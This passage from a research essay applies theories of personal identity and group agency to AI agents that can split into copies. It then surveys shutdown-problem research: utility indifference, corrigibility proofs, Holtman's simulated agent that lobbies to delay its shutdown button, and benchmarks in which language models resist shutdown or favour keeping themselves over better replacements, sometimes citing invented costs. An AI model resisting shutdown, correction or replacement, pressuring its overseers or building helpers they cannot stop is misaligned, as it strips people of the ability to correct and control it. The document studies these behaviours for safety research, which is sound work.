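Parfit could answer that if unity is needed only for coordination, he was right that personal identity is not deep. Korsgaard replies that a practical need can be overwhelming even if it has no metaphysical basis. People who share a territory need to form a state, and the parts of a mind that share a body need even more urgently to form a person. This is a good reply for human beings, but software can have many bodies or none in particular, so its need to be one individual is much weaker.

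Another worry is that practical reasons may not be enough on their own. Lecture notes from Pomona College, *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999), suggest that conclusions from the practical standpoint presuppose others from the theoretical one. The forest agent, for example, can sensibly make a sixty-year plan only if it expects something to follow the plan later, and wanting a continuous life doesn't make that expectation true.

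Korsgaard also thinks it matters who brings about a change. Someone who takes a drug to overcome cowardice may become very different and still be the same person, because the change came from their own will. If a surgeon imposes the change, that continuity may be lost. By the same reasoning, the forest agent could accept a split it chose and object to an identical one that a hacker forced on it. An agent like this cares how its form came about, so descriptions of the outcomes it has preferences over would have to include who chose the split as well as how many copies there are.

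### Agents made by commitment

The philosopher Carol Rovane goes further than Korsgaard and denies that any agent comes ready-made, in a human body or anywhere else. According to Bayne's (2000) review of her 1998 book *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane takes a person to be a rational point of view, which is a set of thoughts and intentions held together by a commitment to some unifying project. On this view, one human being can contain several persons if its parts pursue separate projects and each part tries to be internally consistent. Several human beings can also form one person by committing themselves to a single point of view.

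Rovane means this literally. When people form a group agent, some of the thoughts in each person's head belong to the group's point of view, and the rest may form an agent smaller than a human being. Suppose a forest copy spends its days working for a regional body that looks after many valleys, and its nights looking after its own valley. During the day it concludes that another valley should get the water, but at night it decides its own valley should get it. On Rovane's view, the two conclusions needn't agree if they belong to different agents.

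This removes a default that the earlier comparisons relied on, because an agent that stays single is keeping up a commitment and could make a different one. Rovane leaves open whether agents of human size are especially worth having. She mentions, without endorsing, an argument that starts from John Stuart Mill's claim that people are happiest when they live highly individual lives. The argument would give single agents instrumental value as sources of happiness, but it wouldn't apply to an agent that is no happier for being single.

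Bayne's main objection is that Rovane's account is circular. According to Rovane, a thought is mine if I ought to take it into account when I deliberate. I ought to resolve contradictions among my own thoughts, but I needn't resolve all my disagreements with you. Suppose one forest copy favours pines and another favours oaks. They ought to settle the matter if they are one agent, but they can leave it unsettled if they are two. But for Rovane, whether they are one or two depends on whether they ought to settle it.

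Rovane could reply that the project comes first. If the copies have committed themselves to ordering one batch of seedlings for the whole valley, they have to agree on a species, whatever they were before. This explains how existing agents can form a new one, but not what made each copy an agent that could commit itself in the first place, so Bayne's objection still applies to the smallest agents. He adds that a tune running through someone's head seems to serve no project, and on Rovane's account it might belong to nobody.

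### A group that concludes what no member believes

Philip Pettit and Christian List also think that groups can be agents. One of Pettit's arguments depends on how groups vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates it with three colleagues deciding whether to take a train from Chicago's airport. They agree that they should take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough.

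| Question | Colleague A | Colleague B | Colleague C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe enough? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it quick enough? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it scenic enough? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we take it? | No | No | No | No |

Each colleague thinks the train fails one test, so all three would vote against taking it. But on each test, two of the three think it passes. If the group reasons from these majority answers, it will take the train, even though every member thinks it shouldn't. Pettit argues that a group that sticks to this procedure is rational in a way its members' own conclusions don't explain, and therefore has a mind of its own.

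Critics answer that the members' intentions may explain it after all. If each colleague means to keep the group's answers consistent, we don't need to suppose that the group has a mind.

The example matters for copies that plan to act as one, whoever is right about minds. Suppose that three forest copies will plant this spring only if the soil is moist enough, the seedlings are healthy and the frosts are over, and that their opinions follow the same pattern as in the example. They will plant if they vote on each condition, but wait if they vote directly on whether to plant. Their goal and opinions are the same in both cases. Even copies with no structural preference therefore have a reason to care how they combine into one decision-maker, because it can change what happens to the valley.

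Rovane agrees with List and Pettit that group agents are real but thinks their position is unstable, because they treat individual human beings as natural persons who then form groups. If consistent reasoning makes a group an agent, Rovane argues, then it also makes a human being one, and it can make part of a human life one too. List and Pettit find it almost comic to suggest that each of us contains several identities with their own voices. Human bodies give their view some support, since a person whose parts disagree still has only one body to act with. A program that can run as one process or as fifty has no comparable natural unit, so Rovane's account fits it better.

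Joining a larger agent doesn't require sharing its goals. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, the United States pays for more physics research to win the space race. A graduate student takes the money and works on rockets but cares only about a career, a family and the mortgage. Likewise, a forest copy could do useful work for a regional body while wanting only trees in its own valley.

### What team reasoning adds

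Even agents with exactly the same goal can have trouble acting together. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low without communicating. The table gives the payoffs, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second player chooses High | Second player chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players are two forest copies and the payoffs are points of forest for the same valley. Both should obviously choose High, but the usual way of reasoning about games doesn't show this, because each copy does best by matching the other's choice. If p is now the probability that the other chooses High, then High is worth 2p and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better only if p is above one third. To estimate p, each copy has to predict the other, which is also trying to predict it. If both expect Low, both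 will choose Low, and neither can do better by changing alone.

In team reasoning, each copy instead asks what the two of them should do, and compares four joint plans worth 2, 1, 0 and 0. The best plan is for both to choose High, so each chooses High. The copies don't have to predict each other to find this plan, though each still relies on the other to reason the same way.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 2003 that evaluating consequences does not require treating the individual as the fixed unit of agency. To choose the act with the best consequences, we have to know whose acts we are comparing, but they can be the acts of a pair as easily as those of one person. Anyone who insists that the agent must be an individual needs a separate argument for that assumption.

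An object-level goal doesn't supply that argument, because it ranks forests and not the units that could choose them. But which unit chooses can affect which forest results. Copies that reason separately may end up with 2 points, 1 point or none, while a pair that reasons as a team gets 2. An agent that cares only about the valley therefore has an instrumental reason to want its copies to reason as a team.

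### Whether anyone has a reason to join

*Why Should We Team Reason?* identifies a gap in this account. Team reasoning determines what the members of a team should do, but an individual may have no reason to join the team.

Suppose a forest copy is still reasoning as an individual. Joining the team means choosing High, which is worthwhile only if the probability that the other copy also chooses High is more than one third, so deciding whether to join is the same problem the copy started with. It could instead reason that "we" would do better if both copies joined, but then it is already reasoning as a member of the team.

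Hurley's argument helps a little, because if a copy needs a prior reason to think as part of a team, it presumably also needs one to think as an individual. This makes the two units equal, but it doesn't give the copy a reason to choose the team. And if the copies are rivals, as they are over the water tank, individual reasoning gives each a reason to stay out of the team.

Identical copies may not need a team in Hi-Lo if each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, as in the earlier water example. If m is the probability that they choose alike, High is worth 2m and Low is worth m, so High is better whenever m is above zero. The copies reach the best result as individuals, provided that such evidence is a good reason to act.

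Agents could also join conditionally, with each committing itself if the other does. The encyclopedia attributes an account of this kind to David Velleman, who was trying to solve a puzzle about shared intentions. The puzzle is that I can intend only what I take to be mine to settle, but whether we dine together is partly yours to settle. Critics worry that such conditional commitments may settle nothing, since it is just as reasonable for both people to do nothing. Michael Bratman suggests that I can intend that we do something if I can reasonably predict that you will play your part, much as I can plan an afternoon at the beach if I expect sun. In Hi-Lo, each agent would then again need to predict what the other will do.

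Leaving a team can be difficult too. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who do something together have a joint commitment, which none of them can end without the others' agreement. On her view, if Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for her, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Many philosophers think it is too strong to require the others' agreement before anyone can leave. But copies that accept such a commitment give up the power to withdraw when they please, and they should count that as a disadvantage of joining.

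An agent that has not yet split avoids most of these problems because it can bind its copies to a rule in advance, which agents that start out separate cannot do.

### Goals as the boundary of an agent

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, suggests that final goals mark where one agent ends and another begins. He discusses Hortense, whom Sharon Street based on one of Parfit's examples. Hortense cares about pain in the usual way, except that she never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But on Tuesday she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to plot against herself now, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital, even though her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan.

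To Petersen, Hortense seems more like two agents in conflict within one body than one person with odd tastes. He concludes that if you imagine a future self with quite different final goals, you are arguably imagining someone else. If the goals are the same, he sees no real difference between a future self and a distinct descendant. Software can split and duplicate so easily that there may be no fact about whether the robot that planned a task is the same one that carries it out.

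One difficulty is that people seem to acquire new final goals without being replaced. Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, and we think he is better for it. If different final goals always made different people, the old Scrooge would have ceased to exist. In this paper and in *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), Petersen answers that there is no sharp line between adopting a new final goal and working out what a vague one, such as happiness, really involves. Likewise, forest copies that disagree about what counts as a forest may gradually become two agents, with no definite moment at which this happens.

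Petersen uses these blurred lines to argue that a superintelligent AI could come to reason ethically. People can't write out a complex goal in full, so the AI would have to learn its goal by making its beliefs and aims fit together. It would direct its successors towards its own goal, notice that its human designers had directed it towards theirs, and take their goals into account. Since the designers' goals are connected with other people's, it would end up looking for a coherent way to serve everyone's, which Petersen regards as ethical reasoning. He gives this about a 30% chance, and in 2020 he called the comfort it offers "pretty cold". He also accepts that the argument might not apply to an AI with a simple goal.

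The step from successors to predecessors is the weak one. An agent has a reason to treat a successor as its own continuation if the successor shares its goal, but its designer may never have shared that goal. Suppose the forest agent learns that its designer wanted trees only to raise the price of nearby land. If the agent's goal is clear, it has no reason to start caring about land prices. The discovery matters only if the goal is so vague that the agent needs to know its designer's intentions to interpret it.

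### When copies have the same interests

According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (November 2026), a self depends on the content of an agent's memories, beliefs and commitments and on how they guide its behaviour. Each running copy is a separate bearer of interests, but copies with the same commitments have the same interests. Deleting the original after an agent moves to a new computer need not frustrate any of its interests, because the same self continues and its projects remain.

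The copies share interests only until they diverge. Suppose the forest agent sends a copy north. Deleting that copy a minute later would lose almost nothing, but deleting it after three years would destroy its memories of that time and any commitments it had made there, such as a promise to a neighbouring farmer. The potential harm grows as the copies become less alike, so the paper recommends saving an agent's memories and commitments before deleting it.

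This reasoning assumes that an agent's welfare depends on its goals and commitments. If welfare depends on experience instead, each running copy may count separately, however similar the copies are. The paper also provides no established way to measure how far two copies have diverged, or to decide which memories and commitments matter most.

The paper makes an exception for an agent committed to the continuation of its particular realisation, meaning the one running system. This exception may apply more widely than the paper allows. Suppose that two copies each have the commitment "that this system keep running". Deleting the first copy frustrates only the first copy's commitment, so their interests differ from the moment of copying, before either has had an experience the other lacks. As with the copies that each wanted the water, the goal is indexical, so identical wording doesn't show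 that the copies' interests match.

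## How indifference can be built in and tested

A designer can take an agent that has a reason to prefer one organisational form and add a correction that makes it indifferent. This method comes from work on AI systems that might resist shutdown, but it works the same way for an agent that might resist being split.

### Making two futures equally good

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turned against people. The detonator gives little protection, because a very capable AI would first take control of it. The AI would have no reason to do this if it didn't care whether the explosives went off. Armstrong's method creates this indifference by adding a correction to the AI's utility in every future where a chosen event happens. The designers must be able to change the utility function, but they don't need to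 understand it.

Suppose a random measurement will decide tomorrow whether the forest agent's owner splits it into three copies. As before, the agent expects 60 if it stays single and 75 if it splits. In every future with a split, its corrected utility is

v = u − U(split) + U(single) = u − 75 + 60 = u − 15

where u is the original utility of that future, and U(split) and U(single) are the expected utilities with and without a split. The correction is the same for every future with a split, so it doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. If the copies had even chances of a forest worth 100 and one worth 50, these now count as 85 and 35, which average 60.

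If p is the probability of a split, the agent's expected utility is (1 − p) × 60 + p × (75 − 15), which is 60 for any p. Now suppose the agent could rig the measurement in either direction, but would lose 1 point of forest by doing so. The two futures would then be worth 59 and 74 before the correction, and both would be worth 59 after it, so the agent leaves the measurement alone.

Unlike Armstrong's agent, an agent with no structural preference would give up almost 15 points to exchange a guaranteed future as one decision-maker for a guaranteed split. Armstrong's agent values the same forest 15 points less if three copies planted it, so by the earlier definition it has a structural preference. In the formula k + (1 − q)V, its k is 15 and the instrumental value of staying single is −15, so the two cancel.

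The value of k also has to change with the agent's prospects. If better seedlings raised the copies' expected result to 80, a fixed k of −15 would leave the agent willing to give up as many as 5 points for a split. Armstrong avoids this by calculating the correction separately for each history leading up to the event, so k would become −20. The agent therefore remains indifferent after a small improvement that would end ordinary indifference, and an observer could easily mistake this for a preferential gap.

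Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement as the event, partly because its probability stays constant. If the agent discovered that one result was impossible, the correction would require dividing zero by zero.

### Why the agent does not pass it on

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies a variation of this method to an AI with a shutdown button. In its model, the agent acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function covers normal work and another rewards shutting down after a press. A correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed. The paper proves that the agent will shut down after a press and will give up no expected utility beforehand to make a press more or less likely.

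But the agent also will not give up any forest to make sure that the agents it creates shut down. Suppose the forest agent is writing software for planting machines, and adding a stop function would lower the forest score by 0.1 points. Without the stop function, the forest is worth 60 if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the machines keep running, which scores −50 under the shutdown function, and the correction adds 110 to bring the value back to 60. With the stop function, the agent would value both cases at 59.9. It therefore leaves the stop function out, however much damage the machines could cause after a press.

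An agent that doesn't mind if its owner splits it could likewise build successors that do mind. Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between two things designers want from an agent with a shutdown button. Before the button is pressed, the agent should behave exactly as if it had only its normal goal, but it should also prepare for a press, which that goal gives it no reason to do. They note that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, although it still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

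Their version can also lead the agent to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the normal case is worth 10. The correction makes the shutdown case worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. Similarly, a forest agent might arrange to be shut down if there is a drought, as if that made droughts less likely.

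*Human Control* (2023) confirms the problem with created agents. It proves that indifference can make an agent follow shutdown instructions, but only under several assumptions. One is that the agent will still be able to obey later, whatever it did earlier. An agent may lose that ability if it builds helpers it can't stop.

### Holtman's car factory

In the model used by Soares and colleagues, nothing in the world can change the agent's utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) instead makes the function part of the world, where the agent can rewrite it. Like the realistic agent described earlier, Holtman's agent judges each rewrite by its current function, so it has a reason to keep the correction.

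He tested the design on a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press a button earlier or later. A petrol car earns 2 points before the press and loses 2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after step six.

The uncorrected agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to, and with enough power it kept people from pressing the button at all. Changing the rewards by hand could prevent the lobbying, but only if the rewards balanced exactly. When an electric car earned 1.5 points after the press, the agent lobbied for delay. At 2.5 points it lobbied for an earlier press, and at 2 it did neither. With the automatic correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of power shown. It built petrol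 cars for six steps and electric cars after that.

The agent would give up its correction for a large enough reward. Holtman added a creature that offered extra petrol cars if the agent would remove the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. He then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. A petrol car is worth 2 points, so the penalty is worth 5,000 cars, and the agent refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. A higher penalty would make the agent refuse even larger offers, but Holtman warns that it could also make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, since the agent would give in to even an implausible threat to its reward function. An agent that places enormous value on staying single has the same difficulties.

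The corrected agent still planned as if nobody would press the button. At step six it stopped production to build a better petrol line, which it never used. In another simulation, it did not give up even one car to protect its ability to make electric cars, and it could make them for only three steps after the press. It was indifferent between building a second petrol line with a stop function and building one without, when both had the same cost.

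Holtman fixed the last two problems with a further penalty, which applies whenever the agent couldn't do reasonably well after a press. But this penalty counts only finished cars, so the agent still has no reason to add a stop function to a line that makes only petrol engines. For the remaining cases, he relies on his expectation that advanced agents will keep control of their helpers anyway, because they can't be sure what they will need later. When he applied only 90% of the correction, the agent chose the line with the stop function but began to lobby again.

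His reply to Soares and colleagues therefore only partly succeeds. The agent has a reason to keep its own correction, but it needs more reasons to build agents it can stop. The simulated agent also knows exactly how its world works, so the results test the logic of the design, not whether anyone could train a real system to follow it.

### Gaps between lifetimes

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) uses preferential gaps instead of a correction. A trajectory is a possible course of events for the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it might prefer sixty years ending in a full forest to sixty years ending in a bare valley, but have no preference between either of these and forty years ending in a half-restored forest.

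Ordinary indifference couldn't produce this pattern because, unlike a gap, it is transitive. If the agent were indifferent between the forty-year result and each of the sixty-year results, it would also have to be indifferent between a full forest and a bare valley.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. He argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown still wouldn't resist shutdown at random. On his account, a competent agent never chooses between guaranteed lengths of time, because each of its actions leaves some chance of every length, and the agent won't give anything up to change those chances. He compares this to an ice cream shop that picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the server a dollar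 to bias the wheel.

In one of his examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip resisting it.

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip than resisting at both lengths, so the agent allows it.

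Such an agent can still invest for the future. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent scores an action by adding up its utilities for each length of time the agent might run, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose one plan earns $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The first plan earns $1 whether or not the agent is shut down early, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2. The second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

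The argument works only if the agent has to give something up to resist shutdown. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best site, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down. An agent might also treat its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful and can make more paperclips, which could make resisting look worthwhile. Thornley thinks such cases will rarely matter, because the agent would do even better by resisting with very few resources.

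### What the gaps would mean for splitting

Thornley's proposal concerns how long an agent runs, and it permits almost any preference between trajectories of the same length. Suppose the forest agent will run for sixty years whether or not it splits. It could split for the extra 15 points, or it could have a k of 20 and refuse. An agent that is neutral about shutdown can therefore have a strong preference about its own structure.

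The result changes if a split counts as shutdown. Ten years as one decision-maker followed by a split would then be a ten-year trajectory, and the agent would give up nothing to avoid the split. If the copies count as the same agent continuing, the trajectory lasts sixty years and the agent's usual preferences apply. Designers would therefore have to decide whether the copies count as the same agent before they could predict what the agent would do.

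Developers could also extend the idea by training the agent to have preferential gaps between trajectories with different numbers of copies. The agent would then give up no points to cause or prevent a split, even if giving up 1 point to split would gain it 15. Similarly, Thornley's agent would not buy a fireproof vault just to run for longer, even if its owner would want it to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that better evidence of resistance to shutdown would help to show whether this loss in performance is justified.

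Thornley has a partial answer to the problem of created agents. An exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. Making an equally capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require new training, and the original agent would have its own difficulty training the new system to do what the original wanted. This answer is more reassuring about copies than about planting machines or other ready-made systems that the agent could hire.

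In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained this kind of neutrality into simple agents. The agents collected coins on small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. The reward for a coin fell if the agent had often chosen the same run length before. When there were two lengths to choose from, the reward on the second run was about 5% below the standard if the agent repeated its first choice and about 5% above if it switched. The agents couldn't remember their earlier choices, so their best policy was to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

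Agents trained by two different methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on grids they had not seen. Choosing between two lengths with equal probability would score 1, and choosing one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75. The agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents. A language model that chose between five described actions scored 0.96 for neutrality and collected every available coin. These results show that neutrality can carry over to new examples of a simple task, though none of the agents could copy itself or build another agent.

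### Judging the same upgrade from both sides

Testing existing models is harder, because a refusal to shut down can have several causes. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that three models always complied once the instructions explained how to shut down. They also complied when told that a more capable system would replace them. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from the instruction to finish the task.

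In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) avoid this conflict by asking for advice. In their Two-role Benchmark for Self-Preservation, a model receives the test scores of two systems and advises whether a company should replace the old one. The model plays the old system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. The scores are the same both times, so a model that is indifferent to its own continuation should give the same advice.

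The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios, each with scores from three to five standard tests. The replacement system scored higher on average, by up to five percentage points. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model both recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system and recommends switching when it plays the new one. A model that chose between the two systems at random would have a rate of 25%.

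Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Rates ranged from about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to more than 75% for versions of Grok 4, Qwen3 and Mistral. General ability did not predict the result, since GPT-5.1 scored 20% and GPT-5.2 scored 61%. The full results for four models also include how often each favoured the other system in both roles.

| Model | Same advice in both roles | Favours itself in both roles | Favours the other system in both roles |
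|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 23% | 77% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44% | 55% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 4% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has by far the lowest self-preservation rate, but it gave different advice in the two roles more than a quarter of the time, usually against itself. Judged by its self-preservation rate alone, it would look indifferent. In a separate test with real benchmark scores, Claude accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that it may defer too readily, and they accept that a low rate does not establish rational behaviour. However, a statistical test did not find a clear effect of role on Claude's answers, so the evidence that it is biased against itself is weaker than the table suggests.

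### What changed the answers

The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two points better and weakened as the difference grew. For many models, a large enough improvement outweighed the bias, as it would outweigh a bounded preference for the old system.

More reasoning also reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 86% without reasoning to 42% with it. Migliarini and colleagues then varied the instructions for two versions of Qwen3-30B.

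| Added instruction | Rate without reasoning | Rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 33% |
| The company will also ask a competitor | 81% | 39% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48% | 27% |
| Accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

The reasoning version's rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so its fall from 33% to 17% could be chance. The other version's standard deviation was only about 2 points, so its fall from 77% to 68% is more convincing.

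Some models kept defending the old system when it was a security risk. In a variant where the old system was more likely to write malicious or vulnerable code, the rate for Qwen3-30B without reasoning was 78%, almost the same as before. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 55% to 37%.

### Self-preservation or playing a part

None of these models was facing replacement. The instructions told a general-purpose model that it was, for example, a company's payroll chatbot, and some added, "You must speak as the system described." A model with no concern for its own future might still argue for whichever system it has been asked to play, as a lawyer argues for a client. In one example, the model noted in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests, then planned to mention stability and integration costs "to argue for retention", although it had been given no information about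 those costs.

Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the two systems as outside evaluators. Models playing the replacement usually agreed with the outside judgement, while those playing the old system often did not. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.62 as the replacement and 0.02 as the old system. Playing the old system therefore changes the advice, but the scores don't explain why. It would be useful to also test the model as a spokesperson for the old system's manufacturer. If the bias were just as large, the model's own survival would probably have little to do with it. The questions were also worded differently for the two roles, for example in asking whether the company should "fight to retain" the old system, which may account for some of the difference.

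Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds anticipated this problem in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, so one that seems to fear death may be imitating characters who fear death in human writing. It could still do harm if it were able to act on the part it was playing. They also asked what such a system would be trying to preserve. Human death is fairly definite, but what would count as the end of a program spread over many computers is much less clear. Different characters might also have different ideas of what they are.

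In the benchmark, Qwen3-30B resisted replacement less when the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one, as we might expect if it cared more about continuing in some form than about keeping the same program. In the test with real scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger scores. But an outside adviser might also favour a closely related system, because a company could expect fewer problems when switching to it. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether models prefer their own product family because of what they learned about those families or because they were deliberately trained to.

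A newer test, *ShutdownMod* (2026), inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work on a task and examines whether the agent stops, postpones the shutdown, refuses, or checks that the request is genuine. This is closer to a real decision than giving advice about an imaginary upgrade, but it doesn't test whether an agent divides.

A version of the two-role test could measure a model's attitude to splitting. The model would first play a single agent whose owner is considering replacing it with three copies, and then one of three copies whose owner is considering merging them. The expected results, costs and risks of each form would be the same in both roles. If the model favoured one decision-maker in the first role and three in the second, it would be defending whichever form it had been given. If it favoured one decision-maker in both roles, even when the two forms had equal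 results, that would be evidence of a structural preference, unless an outside evaluator gave the same answer.
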